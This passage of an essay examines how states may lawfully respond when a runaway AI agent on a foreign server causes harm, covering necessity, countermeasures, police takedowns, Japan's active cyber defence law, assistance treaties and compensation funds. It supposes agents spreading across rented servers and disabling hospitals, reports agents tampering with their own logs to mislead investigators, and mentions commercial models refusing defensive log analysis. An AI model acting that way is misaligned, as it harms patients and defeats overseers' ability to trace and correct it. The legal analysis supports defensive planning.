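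A state can take countermeasures that don't involve computers, such as suspending a trade concession or an airline's landing rights, but these take weeks to work, while shutting down the agent's server works at once. A shutdown arguably replaces the source state's compliance instead of inducing it, and governments have not settled whether that disqualifies it as a countermeasure. Disqualifying it on that ground seems too narrow, since the source state's duty was to stop the harm.

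The server's location is a more serious obstacle. In the Kenyan hospital example, Kenya might be entitled to take countermeasures against the United States for failing to stop the Californian company's agent. But that would not excuse a breach of Singapore's rights if Kenyan police entered the rented server there. Kenya would have to show that Singapore, too, had known about the server and done nothing.

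### The plea of necessity

Necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to avert a disaster. It does not require an earlier breach by anyone, and the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity* confirms that a state can rely on it against private actors and even when the measure affects a state that has done nothing wrong. *The plea of necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) calls it an "oft overlooked" response to hostile cyber operations. Necessity is the best fit for runaway AI agents because it does not depend on who was at fault.

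Article 25 sets four main conditions for a plea of necessity. A grave and imminent peril must threaten an essential interest. The act must be the only way to safeguard that interest. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. The acting state must not have contributed to the situation. Particular treaties can also exclude the plea.

The Commission's commentary cites the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British territorial waters. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The example supports direct action against a foreign source of harm, but Britain offered no legal justification at the time, and bombing a wreck raises fewer suspicions than intruding into a computer network.

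Courts have been less willing to accept pleas of necessity. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that environmental dangers excused it for abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia on the Danube. The court accepted that customary law recognizes necessity as an excuse, but found that the dangers were too uncertain and distant and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

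Several governments have explained how they would apply the test to computers. The Netherlands counts electricity, water and banking as essential interests. It says mere inconvenience is not a grave peril, though the damage need not be physical. Germany says protecting citizens against serious physical harm is always an essential interest, whether or not the target is critical infrastructure. Both accept that a state can act before it knows who is responsible. The Czech Republic would judge the peril on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Sweden expects the plea to succeed "only rarely".

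Norway's position is the most useful for cases where an AI agent works through rented servers. Norway says that when an unlawful cyber operation uses infrastructure in a third country, the injured state may, under certain conditions, destroy or disrupt the operation even if this violates the third country's sovereignty. Norway's example involves an internationally wrongful operation. A private agent's attack may not be one, but Article 25 does not require it to be.

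The "only way" requirement rules out the plea of necessity in most incidents. The Commission's commentary excludes the plea if a lawful alternative exists, even one that is more expensive or less convenient. If a ministry can unplug the database under attack and work without it for a week, the plea does not excuse entering a server abroad. The plea also stops applying once the peril ends, and Article 27 leaves open whether the state must pay for any damage it caused.

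Critics reasonably worry that a state pleading necessity judges its own case, at least until a court hears the matter years later. That is a reason for the state to publish its evidence soon after acting. But without this plea, a state would have to let people die when an innocent country's officials could not be reached in time, and few governments would accept that.

### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice limited the term "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force. Governments usually ask whether a cyber operation's scale and effects resemble those of a conventional attack. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, observes that most malicious cyber operations don't reach this threshold. In 2022 Albania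 blamed Iran for a cyberattack that shut down government services and considered asking its NATO allies to invoke collective defence, but decided against it.

An AI agent that killed many people might cross the threshold for self-defence, but two difficulties would remain. First, the article in the *Texas Law Review* accepts self-defence against private attackers, while France generally does not, unless their acts are attributable to a state. Second, in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice considered whether mines had been laid with the specific intention of harming American ships. It would be hard to describe an agent that wrecks a foreign hospital while trying to finish a harmless task as having such an intention.

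Even a state with a right of self-defence may do only what is necessary and proportionate to end the attack. Against a program running on one rented server, self-defence would rarely permit more than the plea of necessity does.

### Bredolab and Emotet

Police have acted on infected computers abroad without asking every government concerned. In October 2010 the Dutch police took control of 143 servers in the Netherlands that ran Bredolab, a botnet that had infected at least 30 million computers worldwide, by the prosecutors' count. The police then used the botnet to send the infected computers a program that warned their owners and explained how to remove the infection. The man who ran Bredolab tried to regain control and, when he failed, used 220,000 infected computers to flood the hosting company with traffic. Armenian police arrested him in Yerevan the next day.

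The operation against Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware, went further. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized its control servers. On servers in the Netherlands, investigators replaced the malware with a version written by the German federal police. Infected computers automatically downloaded this version, which cut their link to the criminals and, on 25 April, uninstalled Emotet, although the malware returned that November. American prosecutors put the number of infected computers at 1.6 million over the ten months before the operation, in many more countries than the eight that took part.

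No government seems to have protested against either operation. That is some evidence that states tolerate mild clean-ups, but weak evidence that they consider them lawful. Many governments probably didn't know police had changed anything on computers in their territory, and neither police force publicly justified its operation under international law. The method was also unusually gentle, because the police seized servers under their own or their partners' jurisdiction and waited for infected machines to connect, so they didn't have to break into a foreign server.

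The same method could work on programs that an AI agent has planted and that regularly check for instructions. It wouldn't work on a copy that runs its own model and doesn't rely on outside instructions. Police would then have to enter each machine separately, which looks much more like the intrusion France objects to.

### Japan's active cyber defence law

On 16 May 2025 Japan's parliament passed a law that allows the authorities to enter and disable the source of a cyberattack, according to *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* on Nippon.com. Jiji Press's *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026) says that the police and the Self-Defense Forces may delete harmful programs from suspected attackers' servers once they detect signs of a serious attack. These powers took effect on 1 October 2026. Another power, to collect and analyse communications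 data, starts on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026).

The software developer Jxck (2026) explains the procedure in a Japanese guide to the law. The police normally act, even if the server is abroad, and the Self-Defense Forces join them against sophisticated attacks backed by a foreign state. The police need no warrant because the power is of the same kind as an officer's power to disarm somebody with a knife or enter a house after hearing screams. Trained officers must get approval from an independent oversight commission, or inform it afterwards if the case is urgent. If the server is abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister.

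Approval in Tokyo doesn't make an operation lawful under international law, since domestic law can't excuse a breach. An expert panel that advised the Japanese government in 2024 thought necessity would be easier to rely on in practice than countermeasures, and Japan has said publicly that a state may invoke necessity in cyberspace if it meets the conditions of Article 25. But Japan's law allows the police to act before any damage has occurred, and countermeasures could not justify that without an earlier breach. According to another government's position in the Cyber Law Toolkit, the law of state responsibility cannot justify preventive measures taken before a wrongful act. Necessity could justify acting before damage occurs, but only if the peril was already imminent.

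The first public test came within weeks, in a case involving human extortionists. Hackers broke into a GMO Internet Group service that rents servers to currency traders, and threatened to place unauthorised orders through accounts at more than 70 financial firms. *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 24 October the company asked the authorities to find, cut off and disable the hackers' servers. The company said nobody had used the new powers before. As many as 26,739 servers may have been affected, but GMO is not a critical infrastructure operator designated under the law.

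Jxck points out that the law has no procedure for such requests. A victim reports the crime, and the police decide what to do without announcing it. The only step made public was milder. Five days after GMO's request, *Japan Govt Seeks Website Block after GMO Cyberattack* (2026) reported that the communications ministry had asked carriers to block a website believed to be behind the attack. By early December 2026, the powers were in force, but nobody outside the government could say whether Japan had used them.

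This secrecy protects methods and sources, but it keeps other states from learning which foreign servers Japan thinks it may enter, and why. Secret operations also do little to develop customary law.

### The Medicare breach and a hospital attack

Australia had no lawful route to forcible action over the Medicare breach. The next case is a hypothetical one with much higher stakes.

Suppose a foreign company's agent is disabling the laboratory and drug-dispensing systems of 30 hospitals. Programs it has planted inside the hospitals are controlled from a rented server in the source state. Blocking that server's address achieves little, because the programs reach it through other machines that change every few minutes. The hospitals can go offline, but then staff can't match blood or check doses quickly enough, and two patients have died. Neither the company nor the server's host answers. The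 affected state has sent the source state the address, the times of the attacks and a request to stop them, and after six hours has had no reply. Technicians have found a password in one of the planted programs that would let the police log in to the server and stop the agent's control software.

| Route | Medicare breach | Hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Possible in theory, but the agent had left long before Australia knew | Requested, without an answer |
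| Countermeasures | No clear American breach | Available if the source state owed due diligence and had a fair chance to act |
| Necessity | No grave peril, and Australia could simply close the portal | Probably available |
| Self-defence | Nothing like an armed attack | Doubtful, because the attack is private and perhaps unintended |

Whether the affected state may take countermeasures depends on why the other government has not replied. A government that read the message and ignored it has probably failed in its duty, if it has one. But if the message arrived in an unmonitored inbox on a Sunday night, the government may not have known about the attack. The affected state should therefore try several contacts, including the embassy, and say when it intends to act. No article sets a waiting period, so the deadline should depend on how fast people are being harmed.

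Necessity is the safer argument because it doesn't depend on the source state having done wrong. Patients are dying, and the remaining domestic measures either don't work or would themselves cause deaths. The weak point is the host, which could suspend the server within minutes if it answered the phone. Entering the machine would then no longer be the only way to stop the harm. The affected state must therefore keep calling the host until its own operation begins.

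The source state might also argue that the hospitals contributed to the emergency by neglecting their security. Under the Commission's commentary, the contribution has to be substantial, so one missed update should not defeat the plea. The plea would be harder to sustain if the health ministry had ignored warnings about the flaw for a year.

The police should do as little as possible on the server. They could copy its memory for evidence, stop the control software and leave everything else alone. If the server also handled the source state's ambulance calls, even a short interruption could seriously impair an essential interest, and the plea of necessity might fail. If the server were in a third state, the affected state would need to ask that state as well, but the argument from necessity would be much the same.

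### Entering the wrong machine

A state that takes countermeasures has to prove that the breach happened. The standard of proof is unsettled, but courts tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence", according to the Cyber Law Toolkit. The Toolkit adds that a state acting on an unfounded assessment may itself be responsible for a wrongful act. An honest mistake is no defence, which is harsh on a government with a few hours to decide, but a softer rule would encourage states to act on guesses.

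The risk of a mistake rises quickly with the number of targets. If investigators are 90% sure about each of ten servers, and the errors are independent, they have only a 35% chance of being right about all ten. An agent can also leave misleading evidence, as OpenAI's agents tried to do when they tampered with their logs. A server that appears to control an attack may belong to a victim, such as a clinic in a third country whose patients depend on it.

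The other state may also misread the operation. When its technicians see foreign officers accessing a computer on their territory, they cannot yet tell a clean-up from espionage. Public statements can make a misreading more likely. When Japan's powers took effect, TV Asahi (2026) quoted an unnamed member of the administration who compared them to the ability to strike enemy bases. A government that had heard this comparison might doubt that Japanese police on its servers were there only to delete malware.

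The affected state can lower this risk by notifying the source state as it begins, giving the server's address, the planned steps and a number to call. Police usually keep their operations secret because a warning might help criminals escape, but they have less reason to do so when a runaway agent has no criminal behind it. The affected state can also lower the risk by using police officers instead of soldiers and by leaving the server as soon as somebody in the source state takes over.

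Automated defence would make errors harder to contain. Gruetzemacher's mildest set of responses to a hostile AI includes deploying another AI against it. If the affected state's defensive agent followed an intruder across a border and disabled the wrong machines, that state would become the source state of a second incident and would have a duty to stop its own system.

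## Must other states help, and what help exists?

A government that can't stop an AI agent on a foreign computer can ask other countries for help. Those countries rarely have a legal duty to help, though some agreements require them to answer quickly. The main texts differ on whether an affected state must ask for help or accept it, whether other states must provide it, and who pays.

| Text | Must the affected state ask? | Must others help? | Must it accept? | Who pays? |
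|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Assistance Convention, 1986 | No | No, but they must promptly decide and reply | No | The requesting state, unless the helper waives the cost |
| Tampere Convention, 1998 | No | No, but they must promptly decide and reply | No | The requesting state, if it agreed to the terms beforehand |
| UN norm (h), 2015 | No | They should respond and offer what they reasonably can | No | Left to the states involved |
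| Disaster articles, 2016 | Yes, if the disaster clearly exceeds its capacity | No, but they must consider the request and reply | It may refuse, but not arbitrarily | Left to the states involved |

The two conventions bind only the states that have joined them. The norm is voluntary, and the disaster articles are still a draft. Article 44 of the health regulations commits states to collaborate only "to the extent possible".

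### A duty to answer

States adopted the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on the same day as the early notification treaty. A member can ask any other member for help, even if the accident happened in a third country. The other state may refuse but must reply. A quick refusal is useful because the requesting state can then ask another.

The convention also settles matters that would otherwise take days to negotiate. Members tell the International Atomic Energy Agency in advance which experts and equipment they could lend, and keep a contact available at all times. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory. Unless the two states agree otherwise, the requesting state must deal with other people's claims against the helpers, and can't itself sue them for damage they cause while helping, except for wilful misconduct. Members can opt out of these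 rules on claims.

That protection would need careful wording in an AI agreement, because the company whose agent caused the harm may be the best-informed helper. The nuclear rule covers only damage done "in the course of providing the assistance requested". If a developer's engineers crashed a hospital server while repairing it on their government's behalf, a similar rule would protect them, but it would not cover the agent's original break-in. The company might ask for wider immunity, and a government whose hospitals were offline might be tempted to grant it.

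The *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation* (1998) contains the same duty to reply and could apply directly to a severe AI incident. It defines a disaster as a serious disruption of society that poses a significant, widespread threat to life, health, property or the environment, whether the cause is nature, an accident or human activity. An agent that disabled a country's power grid could easily cause such a disruption, though the Medicare breach did not.

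Help under this convention must concern telecommunications, but it can include engineers, equipment, information and network capacity. A country that had cut its international links could ask for satellite connections. Members also recognise that a government in trouble may ask companies for help directly, and that the companies may provide it if their own laws allow. The convention's main weakness is its small membership. ITU's *Tampere Convention* page lists 49 ratifications, the latest by Cape Verde in 2018.

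### Requests after an attack on critical infrastructure

UN norm (h) calls for more than either treaty does. In 2021 a second group of UN experts explained that a state should offer any help that is within its capacity and "reasonably available and practicable in the circumstances". The state doesn't have to guarantee a result.

The norm covers "malicious" acts against critical infrastructure. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so an affected state can easily meet that part of the test. The word "malicious" may leave out a runaway agent, but a source state would be unwise to refuse help on that ground. If an agent has wrecked a water company's computers, customers need water whether or not a person is directing the agent, and nobody may know which is the case in the first hours.

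The experts also proposed standard forms for requesting help and for replying. A reply would acknowledge the request and, if help is possible, state what kind, when and on what terms. For an AI incident, the request form should also have space for the addresses and times of the attack, the suspected developer and the service that is failing. Governments could agree on these forms without a treaty.

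### Must a country ask for help, or accept it?

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016) set out the most extensive duties for the affected state. If a disaster manifestly exceeds its capacity, the state must seek help from other states, the UN or other organisations. Others need its consent to provide help, but it may not withhold consent arbitrarily. Myanmar is the usual example of what the Commission wanted to prevent. In 2008, its military government held up foreign relief workers for weeks after a cyclone that left about 138,000 people dead or missing.

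A government would often have good reasons to refuse help with its computers. Foreign investigators may want access to tax records or police databases, and some may work for intelligence agencies. Declining an offer would hardly be arbitrary if another country could do the same work with less access. It would be much harder to defend refusing every offer while patients died, merely to avoid embarrassment.

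Most AI incidents would not meet the articles' definition of a disaster, which requires widespread loss of life, great suffering, mass displacement or large-scale damage that seriously disrupts society.

States are now negotiating a treaty based on the articles. In 2024 the General Assembly decided to conclude one by the end of 2027, according to the Platform on Disaster Displacement. A preparatory committee met in New York from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Syria took part in the talks for the first time, according to *Syria joins UN talks on landmark disaster protection convention* (Alzuhairi, 2026). The United Nations has scheduled the main conference for 25 January to 12 February 2027 in Manila, with two more weeks in August if delegates need them. Until a treaty enters into force, the articles bind states only where they restate existing law. Governments that want to protect their sovereignty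 are likely to resist the duties to seek help and not to refuse it arbitrarily.

### Does the source state owe more?

A state that merely has spare technicians can decline to send them, but a source state that owes due diligence may have less choice. If the only way to end the harm is to tell the victim which password the agent copied, the duty to stop the harm arguably includes sharing that information.

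Space law shows how cautious states have been about going further. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, a state that launched an object must "examine the possibility" of rapid assistance if the object creates a large-scale danger and the victim state asks for help. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canadian and American teams searched for the radioactive debris, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million of the roughly C$6 million that Canada claimed. Under the convention, even the state that launched the object has to do little more than consider helping, although it may have to pay compensation afterwards.

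### What three countries received in 2022

Governments often help without a legal duty. The best-documented recent case is Costa Rica. *The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response* (Lostri and Wood, 2023) reconstructs it partly from an interview with Jorge Mora Flores, the country's director of digital governance at the time. The Conti ransomware group got into the finance ministry's systems on 11 April 2022, encrypted its data and demanded $10 million. The science and technology ministry, which coordinated the response, learned of the attack six days later. The attack affected 27 government bodies, nine of them severely. On 31 May another group, Hive, hit the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals.

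The technology ministry's first steps included contacting Spain, the United States and Israel. Spain donated 100,000 licences for a tool that blocks ransomware and sent technicians. Israel provided intelligence. The United States gave technical support and offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders. Cisco and Microsoft provided free tools. Even so, digital services at the finance ministry and the social security fund were down for more than two months. By June the government had spent over $24 million of its own money.

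American money came much later. In March 2023 the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023) announced a plan for $25 million, mainly to help Costa Rica set up a national security operations centre. Defense One (2023) reports that the country's president had asked for the funding, which was to cover training, software and hardware. Congress still had to approve it. The sum is close to what Costa Rica had already spent, but it was meant for detecting and resisting future attacks.

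Montenegro received foreign help while a cyberattack was still going on. France accepted its request on 27 August 2022, according to Beta Briefing's *France Will Help Montenegro against Cyber Attacks* (2022). Within days the FBI and the French cyber security agency had people in the country, as The Record's *FBI and French officials arrive in Montenegro to investigate ransomware attack* describes. They worked with local teams on forensics and incident response, according to CSIS's *Russia Aims at Montenegro*. This help came before officials had settled who was responsible. Montenegro's security agency blamed Russia without offering evidence, as CBS News' *Montenegro officials point fingers at Russia for massive cyberattack* notes, while the government also named a ransomware gang. States can likewise help in an AI incident before anyone has identified the agent's developer.

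Albania suffered two attacks that year and blamed Iran for both. After the second, in September, the US military sent two dozen people to help defend government networks, and they returned before the end of the year (The Record's *Iran-linked incidents spurred Cyber Command to send 'hunt forward' team to Albania*). The American ambassador later put US aid to Albania at $50 million, according to Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023).

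The helpers had their own reasons to help. Albania and Montenegro are NATO members, and Costa Rica's government believed that the attackers were punishing it for supporting Ukraine. The team in Albania also gained "unique insights into malicious cyber activity", according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023). In all three cases, the United States was helping a friendly country against groups it also regarded as hostile. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how generous it would be if an American company's AI agent were doing the damage, because helping would mean collecting evidence against one of its own companies.

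### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The EU has tried to make help more predictable by paying for it in advance. Its Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private security companies under contract to respond to serious incidents. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs it with a budget of €36 million over three years.

Member states and EU institutions can call on the Reserve when an incident affects hospitals, energy companies or other critical sectors, and should get an answer within 48 hours. A country outside the EU qualifies only if it takes part in the EU's Digital Europe funding programme and its agreement with the EU provides for access to the Reserve. Albania and Montenegro could qualify because they are in the programme, but Australia, Costa Rica and Kenya could not.

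The rules don't require a malicious attacker, so the Reserve suits runaway agents better than norm (h) does. But €12 million a year is very little for 27 countries; Costa Rica alone spent twice that in a few months. There is no well-known case of a government using the Reserve in an emergency, so it is hard to say how well it would work if several countries needed the same companies.

EU members also have a rare binding duty to help each other. Under Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, if a man-made disaster strikes one member, the others "shall assist it at the request of its political authorities". Each member can choose how to help, so a country that asked for investigators might get money or equipment instead.

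### What would help against an AI agent?

| Help | What it is for | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and a technical briefing | Finding out what the agent entered, copied and changed | The developer |
| Detection signatures | Searching other networks for the same agent | The developer, earlier victims, security companies |
| Investigators | Preserving evidence and checking for planted programs | Governments, security companies |
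| Replacement services | Keeping records, payments or email running during repairs | Cloud companies, other governments |
| Computing capacity | Analysing large logs and rebuilding systems | Cloud companies, developers |

Detection signatures are patterns that reveal an intruder, such as a known address, the digital fingerprint of a file or an unusual sequence of commands. They work well against malware that stays the same, but an agent can write a new program for each victim, so fingerprints of its files may be useless a day later. Patterns in its behaviour should last longer, and the developer is best placed to find them because it can compare what the agent did in hundreds of places.

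Some requests will be too big for most governments to meet. Everything Costa Rica had spent by June 2022 would have paid for less than seven weeks of searching at the daily cost of OpenAI's search of its own records. Money alone would not be enough, since even Australia, which has a capable cyber intelligence agency, depended on OpenAI's briefing.

Other help is easier to share. Hugging Face lost time because commercial AI models refused to analyse its log of the attack against it. A foreign government or developer could give a victim immediate access to a model it had already approved for defensive work, and to the processors to run it. The victim should be able to run the model on machines it controls, since the log may contain passwords and personal data.

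### What can a source state make a developer hand over?

A government can lend its own investigators, but it needs legal authority to take a company's records. Under Article 18 of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, members must let their authorities order people in their territory to produce stored computer data. American prosecutors can use subpoenas and search warrants. These powers are for criminal investigations, so they may not cover a runaway agent.

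Customers' data is harder to obtain. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars communications providers from disclosing what their customers write, although they may voluntarily disclose it to American authorities in an emergency that threatens somebody's life. It is not entirely clear how far the Act covers instructions to an AI agent. The problem hardly arises with a developer's internal agents.

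Australia and the United Kingdom have agreements with the United States that let their authorities send orders for data directly to American companies. This can save months, but the agreements cover serious crime and were written with suspects' emails in mind, not a laboratory's records of its own experiments. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers, but it can't freely pass confidential material to countries outside the EU.

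Computing capacity falls under different laws. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put certain orders ahead of others, and its definition of national defence includes "critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation". The president could probably use it to get processors for an ally whose power grid had failed, but it would be an unusual way to obtain log files.

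A court can require a company's engineers to testify, but no order can make them help willingly, and a hospital needs someone who will stay on the phone and explain which log entries matter. Companies usually have good commercial reasons to cooperate, and OpenAI offered Australia evidence and a briefing without any order. Cooperation is harder to get from a developer that fears a lawsuit or is so small that it has nobody to send.

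A narrow power to order disclosure would deal with much of this. During a serious incident, the source state could require the developer to preserve its logs and, within hours, give the victim's government a list of the systems the agent entered, the flaws it used and the credentials it copied. Companies will object that their logs reveal trade secrets. That is a fair reason to withhold the model's weights and training methods, which a hospital does not need, but not to withhold the passwords that were stolen from it.

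### Countries with few technicians

In November 2022, a cyberattack took down the government network of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. Officials at first blamed bad weather. The websites of the police and emergency services went down, and government staff used private email and paper. By 14 November, eight days after the date the government gave for the attack, Australian experts were helping to rebuild the network. By the end of the month, about 70% of the servers were working again.

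Lostri and Wood conclude that existing bilateral agreements mattered a great deal in Costa Rica and Vanuatu. Costa Rica had one with Spain and another with Israel, and Vanuatu had a long partnership with Australia. That is plausible, but both countries got help, so comparing them can't show what happens to a country that asks and gets none. A government with no such agreement has the most reason to arrange one before an incident. The agreement should specify whom to call, which systems foreign technicians may enter and who will pay.

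Poorer countries may need help when they host a harmful AI system, as well as when they are harmed by one. If an AI agent rents a server in a small country, the local police may have nobody who can examine the server. The 2021 United Nations report suggests that a state in this position could seek help from other states or from companies. It adds that helpers should not use the opportunity to act maliciously against the state they are helping or anyone else. A small state can't easily check whether helpers follow this rule, but it could ask for two helpers from different countries, or have foreign specialists guide its own staff over a video call without giving the specialists passwords.

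### Could a compensation scheme pay for it?

None of these arrangements guarantees that the victim recovers its losses. If the source state breached a duty, it owes reparation, but proving the breach can take years. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines whether schemes that pay regardless of fault could work for AI that causes harm across borders.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO and its partners ran a compensation scheme for people in poorer countries who suffered serious side effects from certain vaccines. They could get a lump sum in return for giving up other claims. They did not have to sue the manufacturer or prove it had been careless, which mattered most in places without working courts.

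Nuclear law provides for much larger sums. Under the Paris Convention and its supplementary agreement, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault. Tran lists three layers of compensation: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the country where the plant is and €300 million from the member states together. The insurance alone is about thirty times Costa Rica's $24 million. Victims bring all their claims against the operator, usually in the country where the accident happened.

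Both models have serious critics, and Tran sets out their objections:

- **Public money.** Taxpayers would cover the losses while AI companies kept the profits. Vaccines protect everybody, but it is much less clear that a company's new model does.
- **Carelessness.** A company may take fewer precautions if somebody else pays for its accidents.
- **Who is liable.** A nuclear plant has one operator, whereas an AI system may involve a model developer, a small company that adapted it and a customer. The small company may be unable to pay.
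- **Fairness.** When states drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria objected that making the operator answer for everything lets other negligent parties escape.
- **Poorer countries.** Some could not afford the required insurance or public funds, and may not want to underwrite the risks of countries with large AI industries.

The nuclear rule that claims go to the courts of the country where the accident happened would also need changing. If an AI accident were treated as happening where the agent was running, a Kenyan hospital would have to bring its claim in Ireland or California. An AI scheme should let victims bring claims in their own country's courts.

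The strongest objection is to public money, but it applies mainly to schemes that governments finance. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size and how many incidents their systems had caused, so that carelessness would cost them more. Tran also suggests that slow government action may be less catastrophic in an AI incident than in a pandemic, which weakens the case for public support. That may be true when a chatbot makes false statements, but not when an agent is disabling hospitals.

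Whichever model governments choose, paying victims at the end of a claims process won't help during an incident. Costa Rica needed technicians in April, and a payment the following year would have come too late to provide them. A fund could pay for technicians at once, under contracts like those of the EU Reserve, and recover the money from the developer later. It would need an agreed test for releasing the first payment. That test should be based on how badly essential services are failing and should not require proof that an AI was responsible.
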